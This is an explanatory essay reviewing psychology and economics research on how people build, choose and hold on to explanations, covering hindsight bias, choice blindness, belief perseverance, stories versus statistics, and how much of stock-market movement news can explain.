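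It is less clear how much of this was due to the story. Albertazzi and colleagues found that full resets were much rarer when people read that there was no new information. But among people with equally strong evidence, the difference in resets between the story and the urns was too small to distinguish from chance. Leaving out the uninformative details may therefore matter more than removing the story around them.

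Kahneman and Tversky's participants also defaulted to 50% when they judged Dick from a description that gave no hint of his profession. In both cases, useless information made people less sure than they should have been, whereas a coherent story can make them too sure.

### The illusion of validity

Kahneman and Tversky called the unjustified confidence people feel when their information fits neatly with the outcome they predict the "illusion of validity". For example, people are more confident predicting the final grades of a student who got only Bs in the first year than those of a student who got a mixture of As and Cs.

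Consistent information feels stronger, but it can be weaker if the pieces agree because they measure the same thing. Suppose two tests each have a correlation of r with later success, and a correlation of c with each other. If someone combines them in the best way, the share of variance they explain is:

R² = 2r² ÷ (1 + c)

If two tests each correlate 0.5 with success and are uncorrelated with each other, together they explain 50% of the variance in success. If the tests correlate 0.8 with each other, they explain only about 28%, because the second test mostly repeats the first. But the two scores will agree much more often, and the person making the prediction will feel surer.

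Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' grades from pairs of test scores. They told participants that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that one pair was closely correlated and the other was not. People were more confident when they used the correlated pair, which gave them less information. A market report can have the same effect when it attributes a rise in bond yields, a move in bank shares and a fall in technology shares to interest rates. If one piece of news moved all three, they are not independent evidence. Financial advice that closely fits past prices can also inspire too much confidence.

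Knowing about the illusion does not make it go away. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman helped assess candidates for officer training by watching groups try to get a log over a wall. The assessors felt they could see who would make a good leader. Reports from the training school showed that the assessors' forecasts were barely better than guesses, but when the next group arrived, they felt just as sure.

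### An explanation can satisfy without comforting

A diagnosis that explains every symptom can feel right even when it is terrible news. Trout suggests that an explanation may relieve the unease of being undecided, which would be a kind of comfort. But the experiments on satisfaction asked people how satisfying an answer was, or how likely it was to be true, and didn't measure relief.

Some explanations may be unwelcome. Cognition and Culture describes a 2005 study by Jesse Preston and Nicholas Epley in which religious people either listed things that God's existence could explain or tried to explain God's existence. Those who tried to explain it then valued the belief less. The researchers did not ask participants how this felt, so the study does not show that explaining the belief upset them.

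Few people care why candy sparks or which disease an imaginary alien has. Participants in these experiments often preferred a worse explanation even though they had no reason to hope it was true.

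## Do people choose explanations that comfort them?

Explanations can comfort people in different ways. A patient who has been ill for months may feel relieved to get a diagnosis, even a bad one, because any answer is better than none. A student who fails an exam may blame unfair questions because that is more pleasant to believe than the alternatives.

Either kind of comfort could exist without the other, so researchers have to test them separately. The student's kind is harder to demonstrate because the questions may really have been unfair. Psychologists call it motivated explanation when someone gives or accepts an explanation for a purpose other than accuracy, such as comfort or self-justification.

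### How explaining an event changes the feeling it caused

In *Explaining Away*, Wilson and Gilbert (2008) propose that people get over events by explaining them. In their four-step model, people attend to an event that matters to them and that they do not understand, react to it emotionally, and try to explain it. If they succeed, they adapt, which means they think about the event less often and feel less strongly when they do.

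In this model, explaining an event means understanding what it was, why it happened and what it implies for one's life. The explanation doesn't have to be true. Wilson and Gilbert imagine two people equally surprised when a tornado destroys their homes, and suggest that one will be less upset than the other if they can attribute it to God's will.

Chance can also be an explanation. According to the model, someone who is sure they failed a test through bad luck should recover faster than someone who cannot decide between bad luck and low intelligence. So the model implies that people will feel better once they have settled the question, but not that they will prefer a cause to chance.

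It also implies that explaining a *pleasant* event should spoil some of the pleasure. Wilson and colleagues (2005), in *The pleasures of uncertainty*, tested this by giving people in a library a card with a dollar coin attached. Every card named a "Smile Society" and said that it liked to promote random acts of kindness. On some cards, the questions "Who are we?" and "Why do we do this?" came before these statements. The questions added no information, but PsyBlog's *How to Feel More Pleasure* mentions a preliminary study in which people thought the questions made the gift seem better explained. Five minutes after people received the card, a second researcher gave them a short survey. Those whose cards had the questions were in a less positive mood.

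In another of the experiments, people watched an uplifting film based on a true story and read two equally happy accounts of the hero's later life. The researchers told some of them which account was true. Both groups were in a similar mood at first, but five minutes later the people who did not know were happier and had thought more about the accounts.

People did not expect this effect. Those asked to predict their own reactions overwhelmingly preferred the conditions with more certainty. If people want explanations even for events they would enjoy more unexplained, comfort cannot be their only reason.

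Bar-Anan, Wilson and Gilbert (2009), in *The Feeling of Uncertainty Intensifies Affective Reactions*, tested whether merely *feeling* uncertain has a similar effect. In one study, 29 students watched two pleasant film clips, repeating uncertain phrases such as "I'm not sure what's happening" during one and certain phrases such as "I see what's happening" during the other. On a 9-point scale, their feelings averaged 7.00 with the uncertain phrases and 6.43 with the certain ones.

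Uncertain phrases also seemed to make an unpleasant clip about homeless people in New York more unpleasant. The p-values in the two studies with this clip were 0.05 and 0.15, and the effect was significant only when the researchers combined the results. The samples were small, and being confused by a film is very different from not knowing why one's child is ill.

Gregory and colleagues (2021) later ran larger experiments. In one, 397 people watched a film, and those whose film made the world seem uncertain said they were more likely to savour good things. In another, with 201 people on a busy street, passers-by who received a flier about uncertainty stopped to smell a bunch of roses more often than those whose flier suggested order. These experiments again support the idea that uncertainty can add to pleasure, but they tested uncertainty in general, not the lack of an explanation for a particular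 event.

### Does an explanation help after a misfortune?

Wilson and Gilbert's best evidence that a bad answer can be better than none comes from people who had a parent with Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, and took a genetic test for it. A year later, those who had learned that they probably carried the gene were as happy as those who had learned that they probably did not. People with an inconclusive result were worse off than either group. But they already knew what causes the disease, so they lacked a forecast rather than an explanation.

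An experiment by Ethan Kross and colleagues came closer to testing explanation itself. Participants remembered an encounter that had made them angry, either reliving it or viewing it from a distance, and wrote about what they had felt or why they had felt it. Only those who took the distant view and wrote about why reported noticeably less negative feeling. Looking for reasons while reliving the event did little to calm people.

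Other studies have found that people who see meaning in a loved one's death recover faster. Finding meaning may bring relief, or it may be easier once grief has started to ease. The reasoning can also become circular, because if a grieving person claims to understand the death but still feels terrible, a defender of the model can always reply that they have not fully understood it. To avoid this, researchers have to measure understanding separately from distress, or control who receives an explanation, as they did with the dollar coins.

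The evidence from patients' explanations for their own illnesses is less clear. In 1984, Shelley Taylor, Rosemary Lichtman and Joanne Wood published interviews with 78 women who had breast cancer. About 95% had an explanation for the cancer, so the study could not show whether having one helped. No particular explanation was associated with better adjustment, but women tended to be better adjusted if they believed that they or their doctors could now control the disease. This suggests that patients' beliefs about control mattered more than their beliefs about the cause.

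In 1977, Ronnie Janoff Bulman and Camille Wortman studied 29 people paralysed in accidents. Those who blamed themselves tended to cope better, while those who blamed someone else or thought they could have avoided the accident tended to cope worse. Self-blame may have helped by letting people still see the world as orderly. But the sample was small, and later studies of spinal injuries gave mixed results, with some linking self-blame to poorer coping.

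### Where a motive can enter

*Motivated explanation* (Patterson, Operskalski and Barbey, 2015) describes how wanting a particular answer could affect each stage of explaining something. Suppose an investor ignores several warnings about a company and loses money when its shares fall.

The investor first has to *generate* possible explanations, largely by searching memory. The company's surprise announcement may come to mind more easily than the warnings. The investor then *evaluates* each explanation, judging how well it fits with other beliefs, how simple it is and how much weight each piece of evidence deserves. People mostly do this by intuition, so a preference can easily change their conclusion. Finally, the investor has to *stop* looking. Once they have good support for blaming the announcement, they may feel that searching for objections isn't worth the effort.

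Motives can also make people more careful. People tend to think harder about an explanation if others will judge it or be affected by it. Even someone who wants a particular answer usually looks for a case that would persuade a neutral observer. Wishes should therefore influence people most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is when a share price falls.

Patterson and colleagues give an example of self-justification in children. Researchers told children not to play with an attractive toy and threatened them with either a severe or a mild punishment. Children threatened with the severe punishment said they had left the toy alone because of the threat. Those threatened with the mild one tended to say that the toy wasn't much fun. The mild threat hardly seemed a good enough reason to give up a toy they liked, so they found another reason.

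Adults show a similar tendency, called self-serving attribution, when they credit their successes to their own qualities and blame their failures on circumstances. Amy Mezulis and colleagues combined 266 studies in 2004 and found an average difference of 0.96 standard deviations between how people explained good and bad events, which is a large effect by the standards of psychology. People are therefore often happy to accept chance as an explanation, provided it is for a failure.

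The bias may not always come from a wish to feel good. Dale Miller and Michael Ross pointed out in 1975 that people generally try to succeed and expect to. Someone who has passed nine exams and fails the tenth can reasonably suspect that something unusual happened that day. To show that self-esteem is responsible, a researcher has to vary how much the result matters to a person while keeping the person's expectations the same.

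People can also protect themselves from fear by the way they explain someone else's misfortune. The psychologist Melvin Lerner argued that people need to believe in a just world, where everyone gets what they deserve. In a 1966 experiment by Lerner and Carolyn Simmons, students watched a woman who appeared to be receiving painful electric shocks. Those who expected her suffering to continue thought less of her than those who believed they had ended it. In Lerner's view, thinking less of her made her suffering seem less unfair. But the students may have been trying to excuse themselves for having sat and watched.

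A belief in a just world may reassure bystanders that careful people are safe, but it doesn't comfort victims, because it implies that they deserved what happened to them.

### Choosing the most hopeful story

In *A Model of Competing Narratives*, the economists Eliaz and Spiegler (2020) built a mathematical model of the idea that people prefer hopeful explanations. In the model, the public chooses among pairs, each consisting of a policy and a causal story. The story combines real correlations into a forecast of what the policy will achieve, and the public adopts the pair with the most attractive forecast, after allowing for any dislike of the policy itself.

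Eliaz and Spiegler's 2018 working paper gives an example about whether to impose sanctions on a hostile country in the hope that its regime will fall. In truth, sanctions make no difference, and the regime falls half the time. But sanctions and nationalism are related. Strong nationalism appears only when there are sanctions and the regime survives. If governments use sanctions half the time, 100 typical cases look like this:

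| Policy | Regime | Nationalism | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Falls | Weak | 25 |
| Sanctions | Survives | Strong | 25 |
| No sanctions | Falls | Weak | 25 |
| No sanctions | Survives | Weak | 25 |

An opponent of sanctions can say that they stir up nationalism, which keeps the regime in power. Without sanctions, nationalism is always weak, and the regime fell in 50 of the 75 cases of weak nationalism. By this account, a policy of no sanctions has a 67% chance of bringing down the regime.

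A supporter can say instead that nationalism rises and falls for reasons unrelated to sanctions, and that sanctions work when it is weak. Nationalism was weak in 75 of the 100 cases. Under sanctions, the regime always fell when nationalism was weak and always survived when it was strong. By this explanation, sanctions have a 75% chance of success.

Every figure in these stories is correct, but the stories combine them wrongly. The opponent's 67% includes cases with sanctions, where nationalism was weak only if the regime fell. The supporter applies the overall rate of weak nationalism to sanctions, although nationalism was weak in only half of those cases. Comparing the two policies directly would show that the regime fell 50% of the time with either. Each hopeful story therefore fits some of the correlations in the data but leaves out this comparison, which would refute it.

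The stories also become more or less hopeful as the policies change. If governments use sanctions in a fraction *s* of cases, the forecasts are:

chance of success without sanctions, in the opponent's story = 1 ÷ (2 − s)

chance of success with sanctions, in the supporter's story = 1 − s ÷ 2

As sanctions become more common, the opponent's story becomes more hopeful and the supporter's less so. In Eliaz and Spiegler's example, the balance is where the two are equally hopeful, which happens when s is 2 − √2, or about 59%. Each story then implies about a 71% chance of success for its own policy. Both stories persist, and public opinion can swing between them even though nobody has learned anything new about sanctions.

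The model assumes that people choose hopeful explanations but does not test this assumption. Eliaz and Spiegler think it suits politics because a single voter has little effect on policy, and so loses little by being too hopeful. An investor who is too hopeful can lose a lot of money.

In *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) asked whether people reject interpretations that do not match the facts or follow those that sound appealing. In their April 2024 draft, participants mainly fell into three types: those who followed interpretations that made attractive promises, those who chose cautiously, and those who checked how well each interpretation fitted the data.

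A newer draft by Ambuehl and Thysen, with a different design and new data, gives less support to the hopeful model. Participants were generally good at using the data. When they could not identify the correct interpretation, most focused on the worst that could happen, and tripling the stakes did not change the results. Ambuehl and Thysen also found that people can seem to choose hopefully when they have only miscalculated what each interpretation would mean for their earnings. But participants could lose money by choosing badly, so people may still be more hopeful about politics, where false hope does them less harm.

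### An experiment to separate comfort from fit

A researcher could make two explanations differ only in how comforting they are by letting chance decide which one is good news. For example, participants might see a warning light on a machine and know that a blue fault and a green fault are equally common and equally likely to turn it on. A coin toss determines which fault will give them a mild electric shock, and they earn money for accurately estimating the probability that each fault turned on the light.

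People who are not influenced by comfort should give the harmless fault a probability of 50%. If the average were 58%, comfort would be the likely reason, because only the coin toss made one fault more pleasant than the other. The researcher should also measure anxiety before and after, to see whether believing in the harmless fault calms anyone. Another group that receives no shocks would show whether people prefer one colour anyway.

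The economist Jan Engelmann and colleagues came close to testing whether people choose comforting explanations in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), a set of five experiments with 1,714 people. Participants had to identify patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money, and they were less likely to identify those patterns correctly. The effect was greater when the patterns were more ambiguous, and it disappeared when the patterns were linked to gains instead of losses.

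Paying people more for accuracy helped only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer. This fits Patterson and colleagues' view that motives have the most influence where the evidence is weak. But Engelmann's participants judged what they saw, not why something had happened. Ambuehl and Thysen studied causal explanations, but their participants chose between financial prospects and did not face a threat they might want to forget. Combining the two designs, so that people facing a threat judge causal explanations, would give a better test than either.

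### Why believe something frightening?

People often accept frightening explanations, which is evidence against the idea that they choose explanations for comfort. The Azande attributed accidents to witchcraft by their neighbours, and many people today believe that powerful groups are secretly plotting against them. A worried patient can decide that cancer is causing a headache that tiredness would explain just as well.

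One reply is that people find even a hidden enemy less disturbing than having no explanation. This would be easier to accept if such beliefs made people feel better, but *Can Conspiracy Beliefs Be Beneficial?* (2023), by Luisa Liekefett, Oliver Christ and Julia Becker, found no drop in anxiety after belief grew stronger. It followed 405 people in one study and 1,012 in another. People who were generally more anxious also tended to believe more in conspiracies. When someone's belief grew stronger, their anxiety afterwards tended to rise in the smaller study and did not change consistently in the larger one.

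Even if conspiracy beliefs don't bring relief, as the studies suggest, people might still adopt them in the hope of feeling better, just as someone can drink to cheer up and end up sadder. To test this, researchers would have to make some participants anxious and offer them explanations that differ in how reassuring they are.

Caution may explain some frightening beliefs. Mistaking a heart attack for indigestion can be fatal, while the opposite mistake means an unnecessary evening in hospital, so it makes sense for someone with chest pain to act on the frightening explanation even if it is less likely. The cautious participants in Ambuehl and Thysen's experiments may have acted similarly, so their choices may not reflect their beliefs. Fear can also lead to frightening beliefs, because an anxious person may notice more signs of danger and so find a frightening explanation better supported.

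### Explanations that spare someone else's feelings

Concern for a listener's comfort can shape an explanation before the listener has any choice. In *Empathy in Explanation*, Collins, Chandra and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine being a doctor whose patient has a fatal disease and wants to know why. The possible causes were a virus, which the patient could not have avoided, and heavy drinking in youth. Patients knew how much they had drunk but not whether it had been too much for them. The doctor knew which causes were present and could mention either, both or neither, but could not lie.

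Some patients were at ease with their past decisions, while others often wondered whether drinking had been the biggest mistake of their lives. All had given up alcohol long ago and had only days to live, so the explanation could not help them change their behaviour. The researchers recruited 125 people and excluded 25 who failed a quiz about the causes of the disease.

Afterwards, 49% said they had taken the patient's temperament into account, and 51% said they had not. The tactful group mentioned both facts 56.6% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the candid group. When an insecure patient had both the virus and a history of excessive drinking, tactful participants tended to mention only the virus.

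Collins and colleagues then modelled how people chose what to say. The model scored an explanation higher for making the disease less surprising and for leaving the patient with correct beliefs about both causes, and it subtracted a penalty for regret. For the tactful group, the model's predictions correlated with people's answers with an r² of 0.84, compared with 0.58 without the regret penalty. Removing the penalty made no difference for the candid group.

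The regret effect was weaker when the researchers repeated the experiment with 120 people and replaced alcohol with milk. Among tactful participants, r² was 0.76 with regret in the model and 0.70 without it, and the weight they gave to regret was no longer clearly above zero. Perhaps these participants thought few people would blame themselves for drinking milk. In both experiments, participants only imagined being a doctor, and the researchers grouped them mainly by what they said about their own choices.

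Even so, the experiments suggest how someone can end up with a comforting explanation without having preferred it. Patients who hear only about the virus may believe that explanation because a doctor gave it and it is true. Collins and colleagues point out that mentioning only the virus out of kindness can backfire, because if the doctor seems to be avoiding the subject of alcohol, the patient may conclude that drinking was to blame after all.

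## How are explanations built after the event, and why do they last?

A patient who asks why they fell ill can work back from the illness to anything that might have led to it, which makes a cause easier to find. A reporter writing after the market has closed has the same advantage of knowing the outcome. A wish for comfort can influence the search, but people also make mistakes when explaining wars, strangers and companies in which they have no stake.

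### Knowing how it ended

Fischhoff (1975; reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave 100 students in Jerusalem a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage contained points in favour of both sides. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited their raids. The British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats.

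A fifth of the students read only this passage. The others read one more sentence saying how the war had ended, and different groups read different endings. (The British actually won.) Everyone then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been, given the facts in the passage:

| Outcome | Estimate with no ending given | Estimate when told this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
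| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Whichever ending the students read, they rated it as more likely than students who had read no ending did. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students and three other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta. Telling students an outcome raised their average estimate of its likelihood in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

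The ending also changed which facts seemed important. In a second group of students, those who read that the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. The latter gave more weight to the campaign's inglorious start. The students had every fact in front of them, and could still build opposite explanations by giving the same true facts different weights. Memory can make this worse if people forget facts that don't fit the ending.

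Some of this may be reasonable. If the Gurkhas did win, a sensible person might take that as evidence that mountains favour the defender and raise their estimate. Hindsight bias is the further mistake of thinking that one would have expected the outcome beforehand. To test for it, Fischhoff told other students an outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher, on average, than those of students who had not been told.

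The effect almost disappeared for the war, though it was much clearer for the other events. Students told to ignore a British victory gave it a 29.8% probability, compared with 29.4% from those who had read no ending. Fischhoff put the difference between events down to chance, which is plausible with only 15 to 20 people in each group.

People also misremember predictions they really made. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Afterwards, they remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

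Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues, in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated the "ignore the ending" version with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. They also repeated a 1977 experiment on hindsight about scientific findings, with 608 people, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives that effect as 0.40. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* also lists two failed replications of the 1975 experiment. One was a preregistered study by Seda and colleagues, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), which concluded that the original experiment does not replicate well.

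The wider evidence still points to a real but moderate bias. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies, which used many different tasks, and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

Hindsight bias makes it harder to learn from surprises. An investor who remembers having half expected a crash sees no need to change how they forecast. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats this as a form of overconfidence, in which people who find the past unsurprising are likely to be surprised often in the future. The bias can also make a forecaster look foolish for missing something nobody could have known. In a related error called outcome bias, people judge a decision by its result.

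### Explaining an event that never happened

Unlike Fischhoff's students, who had read the ending, participants in a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues explained an event they knew was hypothetical. According to *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995), they read case histories of psychiatric patients and wrote an explanation of why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps, an American volunteer programme. Explaining the event made them think the patient was more likely to do it.

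Carroll (1978) proposed in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* that events seem more likely when they are easier to imagine. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Writing an explanation also makes people imagine the event, so Ross and colleagues' result could come from either the explaining or the imagining.

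Whatever the cause, the effect is common. Hirt and Markman cite studies that found it for elections, sporting events and people's predictions about their own performance. In one study, the effect was still present a week later.

Hirt and Markman thought that people were neglecting alternatives. They asked some participants to explain a second possible outcome as well as the first, and this reduced the bias. The second outcome had to be plausible, but it did not have to be the opposite of the first. A single explanation therefore seems to be convincing partly because people have not considered another.

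### Explaining one's own choices

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot see the real causes of even their own behaviour and give a plausible reason instead.

In a well-known study, researchers asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 12% of shoppers chose the leftmost pair, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the rightmost. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position. Almost everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have affected their choice.

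If position made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.4% of the time, so position probably did matter. But in 2014 the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that it was not the immediate cause of the choice. If a shopper examined the stockings from left to right, the last pair might really have seemed to have a finer knit. A shopper who cited the knit would then be giving an honest account of why they chose that pair, even though they were wrong about the stockings.

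Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller had also objected in 1978 that the effect of position appears only when someone compares many shoppers, whereas each shopper saw one row and made one choice. The shoppers' failure to notice the effect therefore does not show that people have no insight into their own minds.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then gave participants the photograph they had chosen and, on some trials, asked them to explain their choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

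Participants noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of the swapped trials. The figure was no more than 26% even when it included those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Many of those who did not notice gave reasons that could not have explained their original choice. One praised a woman's earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wore none. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

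Some participants may have noticed the swap and been too polite to say so, but most were probably not hiding it. When the researchers asked those who had reported nothing whether they would notice such a swap in a hypothetical experiment, 84% thought they would. A more serious objection is that the choice hardly mattered. People may quickly forget which of two strangers they preferred, and someone holding a photograph can answer "why did you choose her?" by describing what they like about it. The experiment would then show poor memory for a trivial choice more than ignorance of the reasons for it.

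People explained the swapped faces in about as much detail, and about as confidently, as their real choices. If people can explain a choice just as fluently when they did not make it, their fluency is poor evidence that the explanation is true. However, this does not prove that people also invent the reasons for their real choices.

### When the evidence turns out to be false

People can also keep believing an explanation after the evidence that prompted it is discredited, which psychologists call belief perseverance. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, told participants that they had done well or badly at a new task, then revealed that the results were random and fixed in advance. In one version, the task was to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. Those told they had done well still rated their ability higher than those told they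 had done badly.

In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross tested whether explanations help such beliefs survive. Students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, and saw how each had answered questions about taking risks. The successful firefighter preferred risky choices in the version given to half the students and cautious ones in the version given to the rest.

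In the second of two experiments, some of the 60 students then wrote an explanation of the connection. The researchers told most of the students that the firefighters were invented. Finally, everyone estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky answer to five new questions. The table shows the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, in percentage points:

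| Group | Had read that risk-takers succeed | Had read that cautious people succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told that the cases were invented | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Told, after writing an explanation | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Told, without writing an explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

Even after students learned that the cases were invented, 45% of the gap remained among those who had not written an explanation, and 84% remained among those who had. For questions about the original risk test, the figures were 48% and 67%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Explaining did have a clear effect when the three measures of belief were combined, but the size of that effect is uncertain because each group had only ten students.

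The experiment also had no group that wrote an explanation and went on believing that the cases were real. So explaining may have strengthened the belief at the start, as it did in the 1977 study, rather than protecting it after the evidence was withdrawn. Either way, the students who wrote explanations ended up with a stronger belief that they had no evidence for.

Many students reasoned that firefighters must risk their own lives to save people from a burning building, or that good firefighters weigh the dangers before acting. Both ideas remain plausible without the two cases. The students seemed to understand that the cases were invented, but thought this had little bearing on whether their theory was right. One student who had read that risk-takers succeed warned the researchers that nobody would believe the opposite.

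Anderson and colleagues accept that keeping such a belief can be sensible, because an invented case may remind someone of a real consideration they had overlooked. But each student read a case assigned at random, and the two groups came away with opposite beliefs, so at least one group had moved away from the truth.

### Stories last longer in memory than statistics

People forget most of what they read, and what they forget affects what they believe. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) compared how quickly the effects of stories and statistics on people's beliefs fade. In the main experiment, 984 people considered three imaginary products. They read a story about one and a statistic about another, and received no information about the third. They estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review of each product was positive, immediately and again a day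 later.

In one story in the 2022 version of *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, a customer called Justin leaves a bad review of a restaurant after getting stale fish and a rude waiter. One statistic in the paper is that 4 out of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive.

These two pieces of information should have about the same effect on the estimate. Participants knew that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely beforehand, so they should start at 50%. The best estimate after seeing some reviews is then approximately:

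(positive reviews seen + 1) ÷ (reviews seen + 2)

For Justin's review alone, this is (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%. For the statistic, it is (4 + 1) ÷ (13 + 2), also 33%. The details about the fish might justify a slightly lower figure, since other customers may have had the same experience. But the statistic is more reliable because it is based on 13 reviews instead of one.

According to the 2023 policy brief *Stories, statistics, and memory*, stories initially moved people's estimates by about 18 percentage points on average, and statistics by about 20. A day later, the effect of the stories had fallen to about 12 points and that of the statistics to about 5. The published declines are 32% for stories and 73% for statistics.

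This was mainly because people forgot the statistics altogether. When asked what they remembered, they failed to recall statistics in 73% of cases and stories in 39%. Among people who remembered what kind of information they had seen and whether it was good or bad, beliefs based on statistics lasted about as well as those based on stories.

Graeber and colleagues think stories are easier to recall than statistics because they are more distinctive. The advantage of stories grew when people had to keep track of six products instead of three, and it shrank when the stories resembled one another. People also remembered a statistic better if they had imagined a typical review to go with it. If this account is right, readers should soon forget an ordinary market report, which is much like the previous day's, but may remember a vivid story about a crash for years.

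The story and the statistic were about different products, so the experiment did not test what happens when they conflict. But someone who reads a moving story about a rare side effect and a figure showing how rare it is may remember only the story a day later.

### A story about the wrong company

A story still influences people moments after they learn that it is irrelevant, which forgetting can't explain. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts had given an imaginary company a positive evaluation. Participants saw one analyst's evaluation, either alone or with a paragraph of reasons, such as the skill of the company's managers. They knew there was a 50% chance that the evaluation was about a different company.

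After making an estimate, participants learned which company the verdict was about and could revise their answer. If the verdict was about another company, they should have gone back to 50%. Instead, their estimates stayed 1.3 percentage points away from 50%, in the direction of the verdict, when it came alone, and 4.2 points away when it came with a story.

Musolff and colleagues call the bare verdict quantitative information, although it was only a single "good" or "bad". The verdict had almost no influence in most of their follow-up experiments. But the story kept only a small part of its own influence. By the formula for the reviews, one relevant verdict should move an estimate from 50% to about 67%, so the 4.2 points are about a quarter of that shift.

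The difference between stories and bare verdicts remained when participants had to confirm that they had read the correction, so it was not due to people missing it. The difference was also about 3 points when participants learned that the verdict was about another company before they saw the verdict, so it did not depend on their having believed the story first.

The researchers propose that a story makes people imagine the company, and that the impression stays after they have discounted the verdict. When participants described the company aloud, software measured the emotion in their voices. Their tone matched the direction of an irrelevant story about twice as strongly as that of an irrelevant bare verdict. They were also more confident in their estimates after an irrelevant story, although those estimates were less accurate.

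On this account, a neutral story should leave less of an impression. In an experiment with 750 people, neutral stories had only 0.9 points more influence than bare verdicts, too little to distinguish from chance. Musolff and colleagues conclude that a story's influence comes from the praise or criticism in it. But the original written stories had 2.4 points more influence than bare verdicts, and both estimates are imprecise enough that chance could explain the difference between them.

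Participants were only partly aware that the irrelevant story had influenced their answers. Most of the effect came from those who said the story had affected their answer but failed to correct for it. About a third came from participants who said it had not affected them.

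## How much of a market move can be explained?

How much to trust a story about the stock market depends partly on how much of the market's movement anyone can trace to news. Economists have been measuring this since the 1980s by comparing records of prices and events.

### Why prices are hard to predict even when news moves them

Suppose a company is waiting for a court verdict. Its shares will be worth $100 if it wins and $50 if it loses, and investors think it has a 60% chance of winning. Leaving aside interest and any reward for taking risks, the price today should be:

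0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $50 = $80

The verdict will then raise the price by $20 or lower it by $30. The average change is 0.6 × $20 − 0.4 × $30 = $0, so investors with no private information can't expect to profit by buying or selling beforehand. The move is random to them, even though its cause will be obvious afterward.

The size of the move depends on how surprising the verdict is. If investors had been 95% sure the company would win, the shares would already have cost $97.50, and winning would have added only $2.50.

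The theory of efficient markets holds that prices reflect the available information. If the theory is right, a price should stay roughly constant between pieces of news and move suddenly when news arrives, as Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues explain in *Stock price jumps* (2008).

Share prices adjust quickly to published news. Wu, Akin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting the Structure of Press Releases for Predicting Earnings Announcement Returns*, studied more than 138,000 earnings press releases and found that share prices fully reflected their content when the market opened. Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi (2026), in *Accounting for News*, found a slight delay in the response to the reports that American companies must file about important events. Over the following week, share prices moved about a tenth further in the direction of their first response to the text, mainly in smaller companies.

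But prices can react quickly to news and still move mostly for other reasons.

### Economic news and the whole market

In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1988), Cutler, Poterba and Summers estimated how much of the American market's movement came from economic news. They used monthly data from 1926 to 1985 on seven measures: dividends, industrial production, the money supply, long-term and short-term interest rates, inflation and the volatility of share prices. For each month, they forecast every measure from past data and treated the difference between forecast and actual figure as news.

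This news explained about a fifth of the variance in monthly returns. That share may be too high, because one of the seven measures, volatility, is calculated from share prices.

The forecasts could have missed news that investors already had about the coming months, so Cutler and colleagues also ran a looser test that used each measure's actual values for past months, the current month and the next two months. These values explained 29% to 39% of the variance, depending on how many past months the test included. The test could exaggerate the role of news, since a rise in share prices can itself stimulate the economy, but it could also miss news about the more distant future. Cutler and colleagues concluded that economic news could hardly explain more than a third of the variance.

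Wars and elections might account for some of the rest. Cutler and colleagues picked 49 major events between 1941 and 1987 that were the lead story in the New York Times and that the paper's business section reported had affected investors. The market rose or fell by 1.46% on average on these days, compared with 0.56% on all days. It fell 6.62% after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, but rose 0.02% after a bombing killed American marines in Lebanon in 1983.

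Each of these days contributed about as much variance as 6.4 ordinary days. But there were only 49 of them in 47 years of roughly 250 trading days each, so together they contributed less than 3% of the total variance.

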